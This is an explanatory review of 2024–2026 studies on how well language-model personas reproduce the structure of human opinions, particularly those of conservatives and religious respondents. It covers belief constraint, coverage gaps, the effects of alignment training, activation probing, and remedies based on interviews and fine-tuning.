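In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described most citizens' opinions as only loosely connected. Someone who opposes abortion, for example, may or may not want lower taxes. He called this connection constraint, meaning how well a person's views on some issues predict their view on another. Constraint is strongest among people who follow politics closely. Most others form their opinions issue by issue, and their combined views often don't match any party's programme.

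Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared constraint in 28 language models and in the 2024 GSS, using 52 questions about attitudes. They measured it in two ways, both based on the correlations between all pairs of questions:

- The first is the share of all variation that lies along a single dimension, chosen to make that share as large as possible. If every pair of the 52 opinions correlated at 0.1, this share would be about 12 percent. At 0.3, it would be about 31 percent.
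- The second uses the determinant of the table of correlations. This number is 1 if no opinion helps to predict any other, and 0 if at least one opinion follows exactly from the rest.

Constraint was substantially higher in the simulations than among people. The models also put too much weight on the main dimension and lacked much of the secondary structure of human opinion. In public opinion generally, a second dimension often separates views on sex, family and religion from views on taxes and welfare. Without that dimension, a simulation cannot represent well a person who is traditional about family life but wants a generous welfare state.

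Barrie and Cerina then controlled for the traits named in the personas, which reduced constraint far more in the models than in people. The profile therefore accounted for much more of the coherence in the simulations than in the real responses. Real people with the same profile still differ in coherent ways. For example, of two conservative women of the same age and education, the more devout one may be stricter about abortion, premarital sex and pornography.

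Bang and colleagues found the same excess in the correlations between opinions on different topics, such as gun control and sexual morality. On the GSS, these correlations were 2.36 times as strong in Qwen's answers as in people's, and 3.23 times as strong in Gemma's. On another American survey, they were 4.65 times as strong in GPT-6.1-Sol's. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, but the two open models answered each question separately and their answers were still too consistent.

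*Answering the persona, not the person* also put each question in a separate prompt, so a model could not see the persona's earlier answers. The study estimated how many independent dimensions the 15 answers contained, from 1 if they all moved together to 15 if they were all unrelated. Real Europeans scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. The models' greater consistency must come from the profile, which leads the model towards the same type of person every time.

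The problem also appears outside politics. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found that models simulating people's responses to misinformation overstated the link between believing a false story and sharing it, gave too much weight to people's attitudes, and largely ignored their social networks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, simulated the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The simulated people liked too many genres, and the models badly distorted which tastes go together.

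### Matching totals without matching people

A simulation can match the real percentages on every question and still get wrong how often the same person gives a particular combination of answers. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 real and 100 simulated conservatives answering two questions.

| Support legal abortion? | Support redistribution? | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 | 70 |
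| Yes | No | 20 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 30 |

Among both the real and the simulated conservatives, 30 percent support legal abortion and 30 percent support redistribution, so comparing the totals would reveal no error. But 40 of the real conservatives hold a liberal view on one question and a conservative view on the other, and none of the simulated conservatives do.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this fault in the American part of the World Values Survey and in the 2024 American National Election Studies. They took 100 questions from each and treated a person's answers as a point in space, so that two people are close together if they answer most questions alike. For each real person, they measured the distance to the nearest simulated person, and compared this with the distance to the nearest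 other real person:

> coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person ÷ distance from real people to the nearest other real person

Each distance is the one within which 95 percent of real people have such a neighbour, so the result depends heavily on the people who are hardest to match. A value of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would. Each persona included up to eight traits, sometimes including religion, party or ideology.

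| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical method that keeps correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently in the right proportions | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models after correcting the totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

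The very crude method in the third row ignores all connections between answers, so it can produce an atheist who believes in heaven. It still covered real people better than any of the six models did. The statistical methods had the advantage of using answers from the people they were tested on. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected each model's answers to match the real totals, all six did better than the crude method, so a good part of the original gap came from wrong percentages for individual answers. The remaining gap came from wrong combinations of answers.

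Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one, which let them distinguish two ways in which the six models failed. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced people clustered around typical profiles, who were close to some real respondents but left others with no close match. In the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b produced some people who were unlike any real respondent. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more typical profiles than the smaller models from the same companies. They covered real people slightly better than the crude method in the election survey, but not as well as the method that keeps correlations.

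Adding simulated respondents reduced the coverage gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three open models tested at that sample size still had coverage gaps between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need at least half a million simulated respondents to reach a gap of 1.

A good score for correlations doesn't guarantee good coverage either. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares how average answers to different questions rise and fall together across demographic groups. According to Bang and colleagues' summary, neither persona prompts nor further training on survey data reproduced the human pattern. But this test uses group averages, so exchanging answers between members of the same group doesn't change the score. The crude method with independent answers scored 0.994, while two halves of the real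 sample scored 0.995 against each other. A model could therefore pass the test while misrepresenting which opinions individual conservatives hold together.

Neither Barrie and Cerina nor Kumagae and Kaneko report separate results for conservatives or religious people, so applying their findings to these groups is partly inference. The people most likely to be misrepresented are those with unusual combinations of views, such as a Republican who supports abortion rights or a devout Baptist who wants higher welfare spending. A model that overstates how closely opinions are connected will tend to replace them with more consistent conservatives. Correcting the totals would restore the right number of abortion-rights supporters among simulated Republicans, but it could easily give that opinion to the wrong ones, such as those already most liberal on everything else. A researcher who wants to know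 how many conservatives hold two particular views at once needs real answers to both questions from the same people.

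## Experiments on training, prompts and persona detail

Simulated conservatives could turn out too extreme or too alike because of the text a model learned from, the later training that made it a polite assistant, or the wording of the persona. Comparing a finished model with a survey can't separate these causes, so some researchers have changed one and kept the others the same. Others have added human data to see how much this reduces the error, which is a bigger step than warning a model about stereotypes or asking it for probabilities.

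### Models before and after alignment

Companies train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, so its probabilities roughly match how often people write things. In alignment, it learns to be helpful and inoffensive from examples of good answers, including polite refusals, and from people's ratings of alternative answers.

Alignment training could distort a conservative persona in two ways. If raters mark down hostile answers, the model may soften the persona's harsher judgments, such as disgust at other people's sexual behaviour. The training also rewards answers that raters like over answers that are merely common, so less popular opinions may disappear, which would make simulated members of a group more alike.

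*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested the first possibility. It compared unaligned and aligned versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. In the first experiment, the prompt described a persona's attitude to a group, for example a Christian who dislikes atheists, and left a sentence about the persona's opinion for the model to finish. About 40 percent of the aligned models' answers contained moral lecturing, compared with about 1 percent of the unaligned models' answers to the same prompts.

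An instruction not to editorialise or answer as an AI assistant made the aligned models more cooperative, but they still avoided hostility. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the unaligned models' answers were negative about the group, compared with 9 percent of the aligned models' answers. The aligned models' answers also agreed with the persona's stated attitude almost 20 percentage points less often. This gap varied by group and nearly disappeared when the prompt gave the persona's political party.

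The second experiment compared the models' answers with human ones. The models received the profiles of 1,322 Americans and listed four words to describe the supporters of each party. Aligned models chose more positive and less extreme words than unaligned ones. Compared with the human answers, the unaligned models were too negative and the aligned models too positive, and the aligned models were further off on extremity. Both people and unaligned models used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats, but alignment removed most of this difference.

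Alignment made the simulated partisans' language milder, but it also made their party easier to guess from the four words. For all but one of the models in this analysis, this brought the rate of correct guesses closer to the rate for real people. So alignment did not simply pull partisans towards the centre. This combination of effects may explain how a simulated conservative can be too polite about opponents and still too predictable on the issues.

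Switching to an unaligned model is a remedy that requires no human data, but it has practical problems. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer unaligned versions of their models for this kind of research. Five of the six unaligned models kept writing after the fourth word, and the sixth usually stopped after one word. The experiments included religious and Republican personas, but Lyman and colleagues did not ask the personas for judgments about purity or authority, or measure how much members of the same group differed. They cite earlier findings that alignment makes repeated answers to the same prompt less varied.

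### What changes inside the model

If a persona prompt changed only a model's style, a simulated conservative would express the model's default opinions in conservative language. To look for a change beyond style, researchers examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes before it produces a word. Related words tend to have similar activations, so a contrast such as good and bad corresponds to a direction along which researchers can place other words.

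Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, gave eight open models one-line prompts such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They recorded the activations for 9,493 common words and placed the words on 33 scales, including good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. The detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B. Without a persona, words' positions on the liberal–conservative and good–bad scales had almost no correlation (0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" (0.75), and with the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" did (0.79). The conservative persona also moved "hard" closer to "good" and "strong".

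In a second test, Kozlowski and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise from the model's activations whether an action was morally acceptable. They trained them without a persona on uncontroversial cases, such as lying to a supervisor about being ill, and then applied them unchanged to disputed subjects such as abortion and gun ownership. For actions that conservatives would be expected to accept, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 percent with the liberal persona and between 67 and 97 percent with the conservative persona, depending on the classifier. Accuracy on the uncontroversial actions remained high with both personas, so the shift was specific to the disputed cases.

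This is good evidence that the persona changes more than style. The researchers read the activations just before the model answered, when it may only have been preparing the words a conservative would use. To check this for the word scales, they averaged the activations over the whole question. The differences between the two personas followed nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.95) but were about half as large. Preparation for the answer may therefore explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

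A persona can change a model's viewpoint and still produce a caricature. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the two personas with simpler word models trained on liberal and conservative texts. The differences between liberal and conservative matched fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.64. But the texts were partisan news, political podcasts and campaign emails. People who write campaign emails are not typical conservatives, and a model that learned what "conservative" means from such material would probably exaggerate. The study has no survey data to test this. Even the expectations about which side would accept each disputed action came from a language model, GPT-5-mini.

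Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction in the activations that tracks what a model favours. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task from these choices, and fitted a formula that predicts the score from the activations. They fitted the formula without a persona, but it also predicted some of Gemma's choices under other personas, even an "evil" one whose preferences were slightly opposed to the default ones. This suggests that different personas partly share one internal measure of what is desirable.

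They also applied the formula to political statements based on survey questions. With Qwen, changing the persona from Democrat to Republican reversed which side's statements scored higher. With Gemma, the Democratic persona produced a large gap between the two sides' scores, and the Republican persona produced almost none. The Republican persona seems to have removed Gemma's liberal preferences without adding conservative ones.

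That result is hard to reconcile with *Persona Perspectives*, which included the same Gemma model and found similar changes in all eight models. But the two studies measured different things, and a model can associate "conservative" with "good" without favouring particular conservative statements. The prompts also differed. The Republican persona in the study by Gilg and colleagues held traditional values but also believed in individual liberty, free markets and limited government, so the description could fit a libertarian. Neither study tested religious personas, and each used a single prompt to represent all conservatives, so they can't show whether the models represent differences among conservatives.

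### Removing politics from a persona

Michailidis and colleagues tested which parts of a persona make simulated partisans so hostile to each other. They built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies and removed three parts in turn: the list of people and groups the persona loves or hates, its stated party identity, and its 2020 vote. The personas kept their religion, other demographic details, general ideology and main political concerns. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, but three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, gave similar results.

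The gap between feelings towards one's own party and the other party was 15 points larger for the full personas than for the real respondents, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the love and hate lists corrected this. But the personas still almost always described their opponents as hypocritical, selfish and mean until the researchers also removed the party identity.

Party identity was also the most important part of the persona in a simulated Twitter with 500 personas. With the full personas, hardly any users followed a member of the other party. Removing the love and hate lists made little difference, but removing party identity as well produced the largest increase in ties between the parties. Removing the same statements only from the public profiles had little effect. The segregation therefore came mostly from each persona's own instructions, not from its reaction to other users' labels.

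Michailidis and colleagues suggest that persona prompts make politics too prominent. Surveys ask people for opinions on subjects they may rarely think about, and a persona prompt turns each answer into a standing instruction. A Republican who mostly goes online to talk about fishing becomes someone who is always a Republican first. To test whether other interests would make politics less prominent, the researchers told half of the personas that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, but political polarization stayed the same. Adding nonpolitical details to a biography may therefore do little to make a simulated conservative more realistic.

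Deleting statements is easy, but the right amount to delete depends on what one wants to simulate. No version of the personas matched all the benchmarks. With all three parts deleted, the gap in feelings between the parties was smaller than among real people. In this version, 46.0 percent of Democratic and 22.4 percent of Republican personas said they would follow someone from the other party. In a study of Twitter users who followed politicians, the figures were 33 and 20 percent. The Republican personas look accurate, but Michailidis and colleagues cite an experiment that found no such difference between the parties, so the match could be accidental.

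The researchers report averages for each party, which can't show whether simulated Republicans became more varied. They did not analyse religious personas separately or ask about purity and authority.

### Interviews and survey records

Another approach gives the model much more information about a real person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,052 Americans that resembled the national population in political ideology, age, race and education. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours about their life story and their views on controversial issues. The researchers then put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words, into the prompt and had the model answer the GSS as that person.

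The researchers originally reported that the simulations matched participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey two weeks later. This comparison accounts for people not always repeating their own answers. If someone gave the same answer to 80 percent of the questions and the simulation matched 68 percent of the original answers, its normalised accuracy would be 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the researchers' revised figures are 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with the interview and other survey answers, and 0.74 with only demographic details.

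The revised paper, now called *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, found that the extra information made the simulations more accurate on many outcomes. The GSS figures above cover the whole sample, so they don't show whether conservatives or religious people gained as much as others. Some of the gain probably comes from the questions about controversial issues, since a model given someone's opinion on abortion doesn't have to infer it from their party. The GSS also covers many subjects besides purity and authority, so accuracy on those two could be different.

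Interviews should also restore some variety within groups, because two conservatives with the same demographic profile will give different interviews. The researchers measured several kinds of distortion that earlier work had described, and the added information reduced them by a median of 53.5 percent. That figure does not show how much of the variety among conservatives was restored. In economic games played for real money, the added information did not make the simulations more accurate.

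Other tests of detailed personas have been less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations based on extensive data about real people captured individuals only slightly better than empty personas, and still stereotyped people by demographic group. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) simulated real users who discussed the 2024 American election online, and found that adding information about a user could exaggerate that user's traits. One possible reason is that people in an interview mention whatever matters to them, whereas political discussions show mostly their political side.

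*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) built personas from survey answers instead of interviews, using 480 World Values Survey respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each person's answers on religion, ethics, the economy and other subjects, with a separate prompt for each subject. The combined summaries became the persona.

When these personas completed the same survey, 90.78 percent of their answers were correct, and 98.07 percent were correct on religious values. But the prompt already contained a summary of the correct answers, so this mainly shows that the model could retrieve them. The more useful test removed one subject from the persona and asked the model to infer it from the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in that test. An answer counted as correct if it fell in the right part of the scale.

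| Form of the persona | All subjects | Religious values | Ethical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers rewritten as statements | 52.1 | 59.3 | 63.7 |
| Questions and answers copied directly | 53.0 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Invented life story based on the answers | 54.5 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| ExpertIVS summaries | 57.4 | 68.0 | 67.3 |

On religion, the summaries were much better than the rewritten statements but barely better than the life stories. The comparison is inexact because the researchers tested the two middle methods on only 60 people. Accuracy was higher on subjects where most people agreed, so some of the correct answers on ethics may simply be the popular ones.

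The study covers religious values but does not compare devout with secular respondents or conservatives with liberals. It also measures accuracy for individuals without checking whether the simulated population varies as much as the real one. The method needs each person's answers to most of a long survey, so it can only fill gaps in existing data.

### Human judgments as a guide

Researchers can also use human data to describe a whole population instead of one person. In Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the data are Reddit users' comments on other people's personal conflicts. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, each with a short explanation. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works as follows:

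1. A language model identifies the values in people's explanations, such as honesty or autonomy, and the researchers sort them into 60 types.
2. For each topic, they estimate how often people mention each value. The estimate starts from the frequencies across all topics and adjusts them to the topic.
3. They draw random value profiles from these frequencies, one for every human judgment of a dilemma. A profile could give honesty a weight of 0.5, respect 0.3 and care 0.2.
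4. The model judges the dilemma once with each profile in its prompt.

This produces a range of judgments, and the researchers can compare their proportions with the human ones. If an action is judged acceptable in 60 percent of human responses and 90 percent of simulated ones, the error is 30 percentage points. The best earlier method, a mixture of several models, had an average error of 22 points. With the profiles, the error fell to 8 points, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3 percent improvement. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 24 points to 11. Personas based on the commenters' demographic traits did no better than some models without a persona.

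The largest improvement was on dilemmas that divided people almost evenly, where the error fell from 31 points to 5. But when between 40 and 60 percent of people find something acceptable, answering at random would also be within about 10 points on average. The profiles may have helped partly by making the model less certain, whether or not its answers varied for the same reasons people's do.

There is also evidence that the models' reasons became more varied. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values in the models' explanations before the change and 51.3 percent after it, compared with 35.2 percent in people's explanations. This is progress, but some increase in variety was inevitable because the prompt had told the model which values to use.

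Russo and colleagues also tried replacing the 60 values with profiles based on moral foundations, including authority and purity, but these did not improve on the earlier methods. Six broad foundations may be too vague to guide judgments about a quarrel over money or a wedding, and such quarrels may seldom involve purity. Adding "cares about purity" to a persona is probably not enough to improve the simulation.

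The researchers did not know the commenters' religion and did not report results by political group, so it is unknown how well the method would simulate believers or conservatives. Adapting it would require a large collection of moral explanations from members of those groups. A single set of value frequencies for Catholics would also have to include Catholics who disagree with their church, or it would reproduce the stereotype.

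Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on new data. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 sets of group responses to train models to predict what percentage of a group chooses each answer. This reduced the difference between predicted and human answers by up to 46 percent, and predictions also improved for surveys and groups not in the training data.

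Training a model on the percentage of a group that gave each answer teaches it how much the group's members disagree on each question, which training on averages can't do. It doesn't teach the model which opinions the same person holds together. The gain of up to 46 percent combines results from many groups, so conservatives or believers may have benefited more or less than others.

Fine-tuning works better with information about individuals. In the revised interview study, prompts with both interviews and survey answers reached 72.8 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on the same information, together with people's answers to the questions it had to predict, raised accuracy to 75.2 percent. Fine-tuning it with only demographic details about each person gave 62.2 percent. Most of the benefit came from what people had said about themselves, which is expensive to collect.
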